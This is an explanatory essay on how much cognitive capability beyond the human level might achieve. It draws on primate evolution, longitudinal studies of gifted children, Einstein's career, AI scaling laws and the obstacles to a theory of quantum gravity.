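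Culture alone is not enough, however, because a learner also needs the capacity to absorb it. Apes that grow up with human teachers do not become scientists. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a project that gave a bonobo and a child similar experience of language from an early age. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units (words or parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", but had difficulty with requests that named two objects, such as a request to give someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

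So a gain in capacity probably mattered a great deal, partly by allowing humans to accumulate knowledge. But a species can start accumulating knowledge only once, so a further increase above the human level would not bring that benefit again, though it might bring others.

### What evolution was selecting for

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that human evolution is evidence of steep returns to cognition. He observes that our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would not have kept adding it unless the gain in surviving offspring kept outweighing the energy used. If returns had been diminishing sharply, getting from ape to human abilities should have taken an enormously larger brain or far longer. It took a brain about three times as large and a few million years, which is short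 by evolutionary standards.

This can be true even though other apes' brains stayed smaller. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy limits the number of neurons in other primates, and that our ancestors somehow overcame this limit. Extra neurons might have helped chimpanzees too, but not enough to make up for the extra food they would have needed.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to arguments of this kind in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He says that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it should not be surprising if fairly simple changes to a chimpanzee would make it much better at these things. Humans are also better at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, such as surviving and raising young, but the difference is much smaller.

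A cattle breeder who has selected only for meat may get much more milk within a few generations of starting to select for it, because the easy improvements are still available. A breeder who has always selected for milk should not expect a similar jump. Christiano argues that AI developers are like the second breeder. They try to make each system as useful as they can, so they should find the easy improvements early, and usefulness should rise more smoothly than it did between apes and humans.

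This is a strong objection to using human evolution to predict a sudden jump in AI, but a weaker one to the claim that capacity matters, since Christiano doesn't deny that a somewhat different ape brain can do far more science. Yudkowsky often points out that evolution did not select humans for physics or space travel. Our ancestors got better at tasks like making tools and dealing with one another, and the same abilities turned out to work for quantum mechanics. This suggests that some cognitive improvements are very general, even when the selection that produces them is narrow.

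Christiano's argument also implies that if evolution never selected humans for physics, fairly simple changes might make a human mind much better at it too. A process that did select for physics might find large gains just above the human level, even if it found them gradually. That depends on how many easy improvements evolution left, which a comparison of humans with chimpanzees cannot show.

### One transition

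Only one species that we know of has developed science, so we have only one case to learn from. Suppose a chimpanzee's capacity is 1 and a human's is 3. Achievement might rise steeply from 1 to 3 and beyond. Or it might stay low until some threshold, perhaps 2.5, jump once culture begins to accumulate, and then rise slowly. Both curves fit what we observe at 1 and 3, but they give very different predictions for 3.3.

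Extinct species provide some points between apes and humans, though not very clear ones. *Homo erectus* had a brain roughly twice the size of a chimpanzee's, and its populations made similar stone hand axes for more than a million years. Herrmann and colleagues note that there are few signs of elaborate cultural differences between its groups. *Homo erectus* therefore seems to have achieved much less than modern humans, whose brains are about half as large again, which favours a threshold somewhere in the later part of the range. But stone survives much better than wood, songs or plans, so archaeologists may be underestimating what *Homo erectus* achieved. Later humans also lived in larger populations, with more people to invent things, and had more time to build on what they knew.

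It is also no coincidence that we are past the transition, since only a species that had passed it could ask about it. Bostrom has suggested that humans are probably close to the stupidest species that could start a technological civilisation, because we started one as soon as we could. If so, there is no reason to think we are near any upper limit on intelligence. But we can't infer from the size of our lead over chimpanzees how much more a better mind would achieve, because that lead includes everything culture has added since.

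No amount of teaching has enabled an ape to do what ordinary children do, so extra capacity sometimes makes a large difference. The comparison is much weaker evidence that a mind 10 per cent better than a physicist's would find a theory of quantum gravity. Such a mind would differ from the physicist's far less than a human's differs from a chimpanzee's, and it would have access to the same accumulated knowledge as the physicist.

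## What differences between people show

People differ from one another in cognitive capacity far less than they differ from chimpanzees, so comparing people with each other is a better guide to what a slightly more capable mind might achieve. Psychologists have tested children and followed them for decades to see what they went on to do.

### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line on which the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, well past the mouse and the chimpanzee, with much more room beyond them. He means this to correct the usual picture, which puts the two far apart. The main reason for placing them so close is that all human brains have nearly the same design, compared with the brains of other animals or with other possible minds.

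*The range of human intelligence*, a page from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, gives data on differences in performance. The most productive researchers in a laboratory often publish at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to about 2,800 for a world champion, and under the Elo formula a gap of 2,000 points means odds of 100,000 to 1 in favor of the stronger player.

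AI Impacts also looks at how long machines took to cross the range of human performance. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from a rating of 1,300 to 2,800, and Go programs took about 25 to cover most of the range from beginner to top professional. If crossing the range took little engineering effort, they should have done it faster. But AI Impacts concedes that most of its examples are board games, and board games may be unusual.

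The two sides are measuring different things, so Yudkowsky's line may be right about hardware while AI Impacts is right about performance. Runners' bodies have nearly the same design, yet the fastest runner can run a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre one takes. Brains that look alike to an anatomist could differ just as much in what they do.

The range of performance depends on what one measures. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities with natural units, such as running speed, and often found that the best did only two or three times as well as the worst. The ratio for published papers is far larger, since many people publish none. Both could be true if output is the product of several abilities, as in Shockley's account of scientific papers.

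People may also differ in intelligence for reasons that have little bearing on how to build a better mind. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so everyone carries some. If these mutations impair thinking, people will differ in intelligence even if the human brain is very hard to improve. AI Impacts observes that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it.

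### Giving a college test to twelve-year-olds

In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University to find mathematically talented children and help them learn faster. Ordinary school tests were too easy to distinguish between these children, who all scored near the top. Stanley's team therefore took children who scored in the top 3 per cent on such a test and gave them the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students four or five years older. Few had studied algebra, so they had to reason their way through much of the mathematics section, which has a maximum score of 800.

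*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) compares three groups followed to age 33. Children could also qualify for the first two groups through the verbal section, but the third row includes only those who scored at least 700 in mathematics. The last column covers only men because the third group had just 24 women.

| Years tested | Mathematics score needed | Rarity | Any doctorate | Men with a doctorate in mathematics, engineering, computing or physical science |
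|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | 390 | 1 in 100 | about 25% | 5.6% |
| 1976–1979 | 500 | 1 in 200 | over 30% | 13.1% |
| 1980–1983 | 700 | 1 in 10,000 | over 50% | 28.0% |

About 1 per cent of Americans earn a doctorate, counting degrees in law and medicine. The overall rate doubled from the first group to the third, while the men's rate in mathematical and physical subjects rose fivefold. So the advantage of a higher score depends a good deal on which achievement one counts. But the three groups grew up at slightly different times, and computing in particular offered more opportunities to the later ones.

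Wai (2005) avoided that problem by comparing people within the first two groups. All of them were in the top 1 per cent for their age, but at about age 12 the top quarter had averaged 620 in mathematics and the bottom quarter 455. More than twenty years later, the top quarter had done better on every outcome examined, including doctorates, patents, income and tenure (a permanent post) at a leading American university. In an earlier comparison of the two quarters, the top quarter was clearly ahead on more than 90 per cent of 37 educational measures.

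*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes a larger comparison of more than 2,300 participants, ranked by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. Over 25 years later, the top quarter were much more likely than the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published scientific research or secured a patent. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population, in which fewer than 2 per cent earn a doctorate, about 1 per cent hold a patent and under 1 per cent publish a scientific paper.

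*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, 2008) tested whether high scorers publish more only because they get into better graduate schools. It sorted 1,586 participants by their highest degree and found that, among people with the same level of degree, those with higher scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

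These results are good evidence against a ceiling on the usefulness of ability, at least within the top 1 per cent, but weaker evidence of steep returns. Kell (2013) followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on either section, and Makel (2016) followed 259 equally able people whom Duke University had identified. Of the first sample, 44 per cent had doctorates, 15 per cent had patents and 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university by about the age of 40. The figures for the second sample were 37, 9 and 4.3 per cent. Among the study's first two groups, who were in the top 1 per cent, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university four decades after testing (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*). So people whose scores were about a hundred times rarer were between one and two times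 as likely to have such posts, though they had had roughly ten fewer years to get them.

### The threshold hypothesis

Many people believe that ability stops mattering above a certain level. Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, says this level is usually put at an IQ of 120, which about one person in eleven exceeds. In 2005, 79 academics signed a letter to *Science* saying there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers.

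Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, distinguish several versions of the idea that creativity depends on a threshold of ability. In one, ability and creativity rise together up to the threshold and are unrelated above it. In another, ability is necessary for creative achievement but does not guarantee it. The second version is much easier to defend, and it allows extra ability to keep helping at every level.

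In 2013 Emanuel Jauk and colleagues looked for a threshold in 297 people without deciding beforehand where it should be. They fitted two straight lines to the data and located the point where the slope changed. In tests of inventive thinking, that point was an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas people produced, about 100 for producing at least two original ideas, and about 120 for producing many original ideas. They found no threshold for creative achievement, meaning what people had made or done. The best-known modern evidence for a threshold therefore concerns performance on creativity tests.

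Wai and Brown note that larger studies have found no threshold even there, and that the thresholds reported in other studies differ. The psychologist J. P. Guilford, who popularised the idea, could not find support for it in his own data.

Data can also seem to show a threshold where none exists. Suppose creativity rises with IQ along a straight line, and the correlation between them across the whole population is 0.3 (zero means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). If a researcher looks only at people with IQs above 120, the correlation falls to about 0.13. Each extra IQ point still goes with the same average increase in creativity, but these people differ less in IQ, so other influences account for a larger share of the differences in their creativity. In a sample of 100 such people, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.1, so the researcher could easily find no clear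 correlation and conclude that IQ stops mattering above 120.

In 2021 Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris avoided much of this difficulty by using four studies with 48,558 participants in the United States and Britain. They compared how well straight lines and curves predicted a wide range of outcomes in education, work, health and social life from test scores. They found that curves were rarely noticeably better, and they found no level above which higher scores stopped helping. But few people in representative samples have extremely high scores, and most of the outcomes were more ordinary than a scientific discovery.

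Pay may be an exception. In 2023 Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later pay. Average scores rose with pay up to about 60,000 euros a year and then levelled off, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Because these are average scores at each level of pay, they don't show how much the ablest men earned. They do suggest that something other than ability decides who gets the very highest pay.

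### Terman and the two missing laureates

Critics of intelligence tests often cite a study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in California in 1921. He selected about 1,500 children, most with IQs of at least 140, and followed them through life. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, whom he had tested as boys and rejected, both did. Shockley later tried to explain why some scientists publish so much more than others.

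Lubinski and Benbow blame the test, which was highly verbal, and think a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified both boys. One participant in their own study, selected as a child by a mathematics test, won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, at 31.

Even a good test would probably have missed future laureates, because there are so few of them. Suppose one child in 100,000 will win a Nobel Prize in science, and children with IQs above 140 are twenty times as likely to win as the average child. Terman's 1,500 children would then win 0.3 prizes on average, with about a 74 per cent chance of winning none. Only about 0.4 per cent of children have IQs above 140, so 92 per cent of future laureates would come from the rest. Even if the selected children were a hundred times as likely to win, they would have a 22 per cent chance of winning no prizes. In 2020 Russell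 Warne and colleagues simulated Terman's selection and reached a similar conclusion, finding that the rarity of the prize and the high cut-off mattered more than errors in the test.

### Opportunity, talent and persistence

The adult achievements in these studies came long after the tests, so they cannot have caused the scores. But a third factor, such as educated parents, might raise both. The correlations are also modest. Wai and Brown cite a combined analysis of many studies in which the correlation between ability and creative achievement was 0.16 in general and 0.19 in science, so ability accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in achievement.

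A weak correlation can still matter at the extremes. If ability and achievement both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2, a person of average ability has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being in the top 1 per cent for achievement. Someone three standard deviations above average in ability has about a 3.9 per cent chance, more than four times as high.

High scores may also bring children extra opportunities. A reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's post relays an objection from Hoel, the neuroscientist who doubts that superintelligence is possible. Hoel points out that 95 per cent of the people in one study of the most able group had used some form of accelerated schooling. Stanley had set out to help gifted children as well as observe them. A child who scored 500 could cover a full high-school course in a three-week summer programme, and one who scored 700 could cover at least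 twice as much. This suggests that the higher scorers learned faster, but it also gave them a longer head start.

In Stanley's study, participants who had more scientific and mathematical opportunities before college were more likely to earn scientific doctorates, publish and secure patents, even after researchers made some allowance for their mathematics scores. This could partly reflect motivation, since keen students may seek out more courses.

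The kind of ability matters as well as the amount. Park (2007) studied 2,409 participants and found that those relatively stronger in mathematics tended to succeed in science and technology, and those relatively stronger in verbal reasoning in the humanities. Researchers gave 563 participants tests of spatial ability, such as imagining how a shape would look when rotated. By the age of 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Their mathematics and verbal scores explained 10.5 per cent of the variation in which of four fields they had succeeded in, and spatial ability explained another 7.5 per cent. A person with somewhat higher general ability might therefore achieve less in physics than one whose strengths suited physics better.

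Persistence is harder to measure, but one comparison suggests that it matters. In 1992 the study added 714 students who had recently begun graduate work in leading departments of science, mathematics and engineering. About ten years later, 26.6 per cent of them had patents, compared with 19 per cent of people whose mathematics scores at age 12 had been in the top 1 in 10,000. The graduate students had already chosen careers in which patents are common, and had shown that they could do the work and wanted to. In a later follow-up, those who had become leaders in their fields worked longer hours than those who had not.

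### Einstein and his rivals

These studies include too few of the very best scientists to show much about them. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (Towards Keeperhood, 2024) argues from Einstein's career that small differences in intelligence have especially large effects at the top. In 1905, while working in a patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained the random motion of tiny particles in a fluid, introduced special relativity and derived E = mc². The author thinks Einstein was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, and that his brain can't have needed three times as much training as theirs. If so, an AI system that reached Einstein's level might become much more capable after a small further improvement.

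A reader of the post restates the argument more precisely. If intelligence follows a bell curve, the most intelligent person is probably only slightly ahead of the second. But one of the most intelligent people achieved far more than his rivals, so above some level a little more intelligence must produce much more output.

The first premise is correct for a bell curve. Among N people, the expected gap between the best and the second best is roughly one standard deviation divided by √(2 ln N). For the world's population in 1900, about 1.6 billion, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, or a little over two IQ points. But IQ scores follow a bell curve only because testers map ranks onto one. The real gap in capacity between Einstein and his nearest rival could have been much larger, and then we wouldn't need steep returns to explain his achievements.

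The second premise is also doubtful, because credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. Suppose one physicist needs ten years to solve each of five problems, her nearest rival needs eleven, and everyone starts on the next problem as soon as someone solves the previous one. She will make all five discoveries, just as she would if he needed a hundred years for each. As another reader objects, Einstein got ahead because he was somewhat more insightful than anyone else alive, and we can infer almost nothing from this about how much intelligence can do in absolute terms.

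A better measure of Einstein's lead is how long the rest of physics would have taken without him. For some of his 1905 work, it probably wouldn't have taken long. Marian Smoluchowski published his own explanation of the random motion of particles in 1906, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics of special relativity. Light quanta support the post better, because most physicists rejected them until the early 1920s. The post suggests that physicists often rejected Einstein's theories because they couldn't understand them, but Robert Millikan evidently understood light quanta well enough to test them. He spent years testing Einstein's prediction about light striking metal and confirmed it, but still didn't believe in the quanta. A third reader suggests that Einstein's advantage was that he imagined theories that didn't occur to others and was willing to doubt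 established ones.

Einstein's repeated success is still evidence that he was more able than his peers. If twenty equally able physicists had competed for four independent discoveries, the chance that the same person would make all four would have been 1 in 8,000. But someone who wins consistently may be only slightly more able than the others, or much more able.

Even a large lead might have a cause that does not apply to machines. One reply to the post proposes that evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so most brains are poorly adjusted for it, and Einstein's happened to be well adjusted. AI developers already train their systems for abstract reasoning, so they should not expect one lucky adjustment to produce a similar leap. This is close to Christiano's objection to forecasting AI progress from the step from apes to humans.

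### Why brains of similar size differ so much

The size of AI models suggests another way to estimate how much people should differ. A language model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls steadily but slowly as the model grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, when data and computing power were plentiful,

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Doubling N reduces the loss by about 5 per cent, and increasing it by 10 per cent, which is about how much human brains vary in size, reduces the loss by only 0.7 per cent. If brains followed a similar law, people should differ very little, yet some make scientific discoveries and others struggle with simple puzzles. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a post on an AI forum, presents this as a paradox and considers four ways out.

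A tiny reduction in loss might make many more tasks achievable, just as a small gain in accuracy per token can turn a nearly useless calculator into a reliable one. Or the differences might really be tiny, and seem large only because tests leave out what nearly everyone can do and what nobody can. The author thinks this is only part of the answer, since the ability to advance technology is useful by any standard.

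The author's third suggestion is that people differ mainly in something other than brain size. Harmful mutations might make signals in the brain noisier, for example. Noise would do little harm to quick, parallel tasks such as recognising an object, but errors would build up over a long chain of reasoning. Two people with brains of the same size could therefore differ greatly in how long a chain they could manage. People with higher IQs tend to react slightly faster to sights and sounds, as they might if their brains needed less time to average out the noise.

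Finally, some people's brains might be better designed and so get more from the same number of neurons. The author considers this less likely, because large differences in design should show up in brain scans, and because test scores vary smoothly instead of falling into separate groups.

Several replies question whether there is a paradox. Researchers can change the size of an AI model and keep everything else the same, but two people's brains differ in many small ways. One reply compares people's brains to models trained with slightly different settings on faulty chips. The effect of size could be clear in the averages for whole species and almost undetectable between individuals, which would fit the modest correlation between brain size and IQ. Another reply points out that people choose what to practise. It gives the example of the writer's eight-year-old, who thinks about mathematics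 so constantly that he interrupted a dinner conversation to announce a discovery about exponents. Such a child gets far more mathematical experience than his classmates.

The author favours a mixture of the first and third explanations, which have different implications for minds above the human level. If a small reduction in loss makes many more tasks possible, increasing the size of a mind might keep improving its abilities for a long time. If people differ mainly because of harmful mutations, a mind free of them could surpass every human without being larger, but this kind of improvement would end once the mutations were gone. Everyone alive carries some harmful mutations, so nobody knows how well a human brain would work without them.

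## Quantum gravity: whether the obstacle is intelligence, evidence or something else

Able people have worked on quantum gravity for most of a century without finding a widely accepted theory. They may lack intelligence, evidence or mathematics, or they may have worked on the wrong problems.

### Why the usual method fails

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime (space and time taken together) by matter and energy. A freely falling body follows the straightest path through this curved spacetime. Einstein's equations relate the curvature at each place to the matter and energy there, but in quantum mechanics, matter generally has no definite place. An electron can be in a superposition, a combination of being in one place and being in another, and the theory gives only the probability of finding it in either. If a heavy ball were in a superposition of two places,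 general relativity would not specify how the spacetime around it curves.

The standard way to build a quantum theory of a force is to treat the force as a field whose ripples come in packets, called quanta. The quanta of the electromagnetic field are photons, and those of gravity would be gravitons, small ripples in a fixed background spacetime. To calculate how two particles scatter off each other, physicists add up the ways it can happen, starting with the exchange of a single quantum. More complicated ways contain loops, in which quanta briefly appear and vanish. A quantum in a loop can have any energy, and the sum over all energies is often infinite.

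In electromagnetism, the infinities can be removed because they affect only a few quantities, such as the electron's mass and charge. Physicists insert the measured values of these quantities, and every other prediction comes out finite. This procedure, called renormalisation, works partly because the strength of electromagnetism is a pure number, about 1/137.

Newton's constant G, which sets the strength of gravity, is not a pure number. In the units that particle physicists use, it is one divided by an energy squared:

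G = 1/E_P², where E_P ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 GeV

E_P is the Planck energy, and one GeV is roughly the energy of a proton's mass. A probability has no units, so each G in a calculation must be multiplied by two powers of energy to cancel its units. The strength of gravity in a collision of energy E is therefore about GE², or (E/E_P)². Each extra loop adds another factor of G and two more powers of energy, so it can produce an infinity of a new form, which none of the existing constants can absorb. Physicists then have to add a new term with its own constant, whose value only an experiment could supply. The number of constants they need grows without limit as they include more loops.

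Lucky cancellations might have prevented this. In 1974 Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman showed that the infinities from one loop cancel if the universe contains no matter. In 1985 Marc Goroff and Augusto Sagnotti finished the much longer calculation for two loops and found an infinite term containing the cube of the curvature, with a coefficient of 209/2880 apart from some powers of π. If the coefficient had been zero, the method would have kept working for at least one more step. The Spanish technology site Xataka describes this as a dead end where physicists have been stuck since 1985.

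At low energies the unknown constants hardly matter. Even in collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, which reach 13,600 GeV, (E/E_P)² is only about 10^−30. Physicists can calculate the main quantum correction to Newton's law, which changes the gravitational energy of two bodies a metre apart by about three parts in 10^70. Near the Planck energy, however, all the terms become about equally large, so a prediction would require infinitely many measurements. Physicists expect such energies at the centres of black holes and at the beginning of the universe.

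### The main candidates

String theory replaces particles with tiny vibrating strings, which spread out each interaction enough to remove the infinities. One of the strings' vibrations behaves like a graviton. Loop quantum gravity applies quantum rules to the geometry of space, so that areas and volumes come in smallest possible units. Asymptotic safety is the proposal that the infinitely many constants are related at high energies, so that measuring a few of them would fix the rest. Holography describes gravity inside a region using an ordinary quantum theory on its boundary, but physicists understand it best for universes curved differently from ours. Causal set theory builds spacetime from separate events and the order in which they can influence one another.

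Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, doubts that spacetime has to be quantum. In his theory it stays classical but fluctuates at random. He has joked that the share of his colleagues who think he is a crackpot has fallen from 99 to 70 per cent (FirstPrinciples, 2024).

### Four diagnoses

If we already have enough evidence and human brains are too weak to use it, a more capable mind with access to today's physics literature should find a theory that agrees with both general relativity and quantum mechanics, needs only a few measured constants, and makes definite predictions about black holes. A modest advantage might be enough, for instance if the missing step requires holding five ideas in mind at once and people can manage only four. The candidate theories are unfinished, which gives this explanation some support. For example, nobody has written down the complete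 equations of string theory, so nobody can say exactly what it predicts for our universe. A more capable mind might be able to find those equations and work out the predictions.

Many physicists instead blame a lack of data. The Planck energy is about 10^15 times what the Large Hadron Collider reaches. A ring with the same magnets would have to be about 2,500 light years around to reach it, even ignoring the energy that particles lose on bends. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models, argues that people have already built sophisticated candidate theories but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. An AI might produce another candidate, perhaps a better one, but it would still have to be tested against "data nobody has taken yet".

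The rule for updating probabilities makes this precise. For two theories A and B,

odds of A against B after a result = odds before × (chance of the result if A is true / chance of the result if B is true)

If A and B make the same predictions for every experiment so far, the fraction is always 1 and the odds never change, however cleverly anyone reasons about the results. A more capable mind could then only produce candidate theories faster and work out where their predictions differ.

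That second service could be valuable because a clever experiment can sometimes replace a gigantic one. Some physicists had suggested that light of energy E might travel more slowly by a fraction of about E/E_P. For a photon of 31 GeV the fraction is only 2.5 × 10^−18, but over a journey of seven billion years the delay would grow to at least half a second. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected such a photon from a distant explosion less than a second after the burst began, which made an effect of that size unlikely. In 2017 two groups proposed a laboratory test of whether gravity can entangle two tiny masses (link their quantum states), which most physicists think a classical gravitational field could not do. So a better mind might make more progress even if a lack of data is the main obstacle, though it would have to wait for the experiments. It would need no new data if only one consistent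 theory were possible, but nobody has shown that.

A more capable mind would help most if the obstacle is missing mathematics, because mathematics doesn't depend on new observations. Its first successes would be mathematical results, such as a complete definition of string theory, and a physical theory might follow. AI systems have already helped with smaller problems of this kind. In OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), researchers report using GPT-5.2 Pro to help show that a class of graviton interactions long assumed to vanish can occur under certain conditions. But a mathematically consistent theory can describe a universe that isn't ours (Science 2.0), so solving a mathematical problem in quantum gravity doesn't show that the resulting theory is physically correct.

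Finally, physicists may have chosen their problems badly. Lee Smolin argued in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that the profession had put too many of its people and posts into string theory. Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that physicists had relied too much on their sense of beauty. More specifically, Oppenheim thinks in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that it is backwards to start with a classical theory and convert its quantities into quantum ones, because "Nature never quantised a classical theory."

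If this diagnosis is right, a mind that worked faster on the existing programmes would produce more papers but little progress. Someone no cleverer than today's physicists might succeed by asking a better question. An AI system trained on physicists' papers might also have learned to favour the same problems, and so repeat their mistake.

More than one of the diagnoses could be true. Physicists have to choose problems largely by taste when they have no data, and they need the right mathematics to derive predictions that experimenters could use to decide where to look.

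### What Einstein had to work with

General relativity is a useful comparison because we know how the search for it turned out. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel her own weight. This led him to the equivalence principle, that within a small region nobody can tell gravity from acceleration. The principle fitted the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös's experiments had confirmed to about one part in 20 million by 1890.

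Einstein also had a contradiction to resolve. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, but special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light.

He also had one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves forward by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these, leaving 43 that astronomers had failed to explain for decades.

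The mathematics existed too, but Einstein didn't know it. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had since turned it into a practical method of calculation. In 1912 Einstein asked for help from an old classmate, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who found this work for him. The two considered equations very close to the right ones but rejected them, believing they did not reduce to Newton's theory when gravity is weak. In 1913 they published a different set. With his friend Michele Besso, Einstein worked out what those equations implied for Mercury and got 18 arcseconds instead of 43.

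He returned to the earlier approach in the autumn of 1915. In the new theory, Mercury's closest point moves forward on each orbit by an angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the average of Mercury's greatest and least distances from the Sun, and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. This gives 0.1035 arcseconds an orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43. Nothing in the formula can be adjusted to improve the fit. The theory also implied that starlight passing the Sun should bend by twice the Newtonian amount, which Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues checked during an eclipse in 1919.

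Einstein presented his final equations on 25 November 1915. David Hilbert, probably the leading mathematician of the time, had heard him lecture on the problem that summer and submitted his own paper on 20 November. Historians still argue about how much of the answer Hilbert had by then, but he was certainly close after a few months, whereas Einstein had been working on the problem for eight years. It seems that once someone had identified the right principle and the right mathematics, a second very able person could do most of the rest quickly. Einstein's choice of problem in 1907 may have been the rarer contribution.

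Data also mattered, though there were few of them, because reasoning had left a few possible theories and physicists needed measurements to choose between them. By 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a rival theory of gravity that was simpler than Einstein's, respected special relativity and also had bodies fall alike. But it wrongly predicted that Mercury's closest point to the Sun would move backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century, and that gravity would not bend light.

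Quantum gravity has plenty of contradictions to resolve but no measured anomaly like the 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit. The closest equivalent is a formula for the entropy of a black hole, which is roughly the number of digits needed to count the internal states it could be in. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s that the entropy is a quarter of the black hole's surface area, measured in squares with sides of the Planck length, 1.6 × 10^−35 metres. Physicists use this formula to test candidate theories, but it comes from a calculation, and nobody has measured a black hole's entropy. So a candidate that reproduces the formula agrees with other theorists' work, which is weaker support than Mercury's orbit gave Einstein's theory.

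### How much a strong reasoner could get from little data

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate what a strong reasoner could do with a few observations. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He didn't claim it would prefer general relativity to Newton's theory at that point.

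Yudkowsky gave the reasoning behind this in an earlier essay on Einstein's confidence before the eclipse results. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Singling out one theory among 100 million takes about 27 bits, since 2^27 is about 134 million. So a scientist who reaches the right theory for good reasons must already have had most of the evidence, and the final test adds only a little. Einstein said that if the eclipse had gone against him, he would have felt sorry for the Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this attitude was reasonable for someone in Einstein's position.

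A physicist who writes online as titotal replied in 2023 that much simpler theories would explain the apple's fall, so a good reasoner would have no grounds for favouring general relativity. The size of the effect supports him. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by about one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a fall of one metre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. So although three frames contain millions of bits, practically none of them help to decide between Newton's theory and Einstein's.

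In quantum gravity, too, greater intelligence might not make up for missing evidence. By a common estimate, string theory has about 10^500 solutions, each describing a different possible universe. Singling one out would take about 500 digits of data. Particle physicists have measured about 25 fundamental constants, which at an average of four digits each supply about 100 digits. If a mind could calculate the constants for every solution, and the results were spread evenly over the possible values, it could use existing data to eliminate all but one solution in 10^100. About 10^400 solutions would remain.

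Yudkowsky is therefore probably right that physicists haven't learned everything they could from their data. But however intelligent they are, they can't use data to distinguish between theories that fit the data equally well. Einstein's case isn't a counterexample, because his data did distinguish between the competing theories.

### An AI that knows only what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people had written by 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Einstein's success shows that the evidence was sufficient, so if the AI failed, a lack of data would not be the reason.

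The result would depend heavily on the cut-off date of the training data. By 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence principle and used it to argue that gravity bends light, though he predicted only half the correct deflection. A machine trained on that paper would start with both the problem and the central idea. If the cut-off were 1906, it would have to find both itself, and the test would come closer to measuring what made Einstein unusual.

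Michael Hla trained a small model on writing from before 1900 and described some famous experiments to it. It occasionally produced a fragment of the right answer, such as the idea that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but nothing like a theory. Hla also knew which experiments had turned out to matter, and working that out was part of the original discovery. Another group trained a larger model, talkie, on writing published before 1931, which is too late for this purpose. Its makers found that it had learned about some later events, because misdated documents and modern introductions to old books are hard to remove. Even one modern footnote about curved spacetime in the training text would spoil the experiment.

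None of these attempts comes close to a fair test. There is also far less surviving text from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model, so a model might fail only because it had too little to learn from.

### Altman's question to Deutsch

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it did so. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, when Deutsch was asked whether that would qualify the model as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), he replied, "I think it would, yes."

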